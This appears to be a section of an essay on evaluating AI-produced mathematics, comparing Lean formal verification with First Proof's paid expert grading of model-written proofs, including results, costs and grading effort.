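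Checking that formal statements match the original problems takes more work when results arrive by the hundred. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. That leaves about 156 formal statements to compare with the originals, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that they matched.

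In July, Romik expected AI's breakthroughs over the next year to be mostly counterexamples or rare objects, the kinds of problem Open Problems can include because a simple checker can often handle them. Only 21% of the results in the October release were counterexamples. A test limited to easily checked objects would miss much of what models can now do, which is a good reason to prefer Lean despite the extra work for the model.

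### Paying experts to grade proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, takes its problems from its contributors' own research. The contributors have solved the problems but not published the solutions, so each problem is known to have an answer, and its difficulty is known. Models write ordinary proofs and experts read them, which makes grading harder than with an automatic checker.

In its third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. ProofCouncil, a system built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system based on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none.

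Experts can judge a proof's writing and citations, which Lean can't, so Lean would accept a correct proof that no reader could follow. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores, mainly because they were badly written, even though nine were correct.

But the grading took thirty experts two days. At eight hours a day and the roughly $100 an hour that GPQA paid, that would cost about $48,000, far more than running the models. Experts must repeat most of this work for every new system, while a Lean statement needs to be checked only once, no matter how many models try to prove it.

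First Proof's problems may also be too easy to last, since each of the ten was solved by at least one system. Conjectures in Lean seem better for tracking progress from one model to the next, because they are easy to grade and most are still unsolved. Expert grading is more useful for judging whether a model's proofs are clear, properly credited and worth reading.
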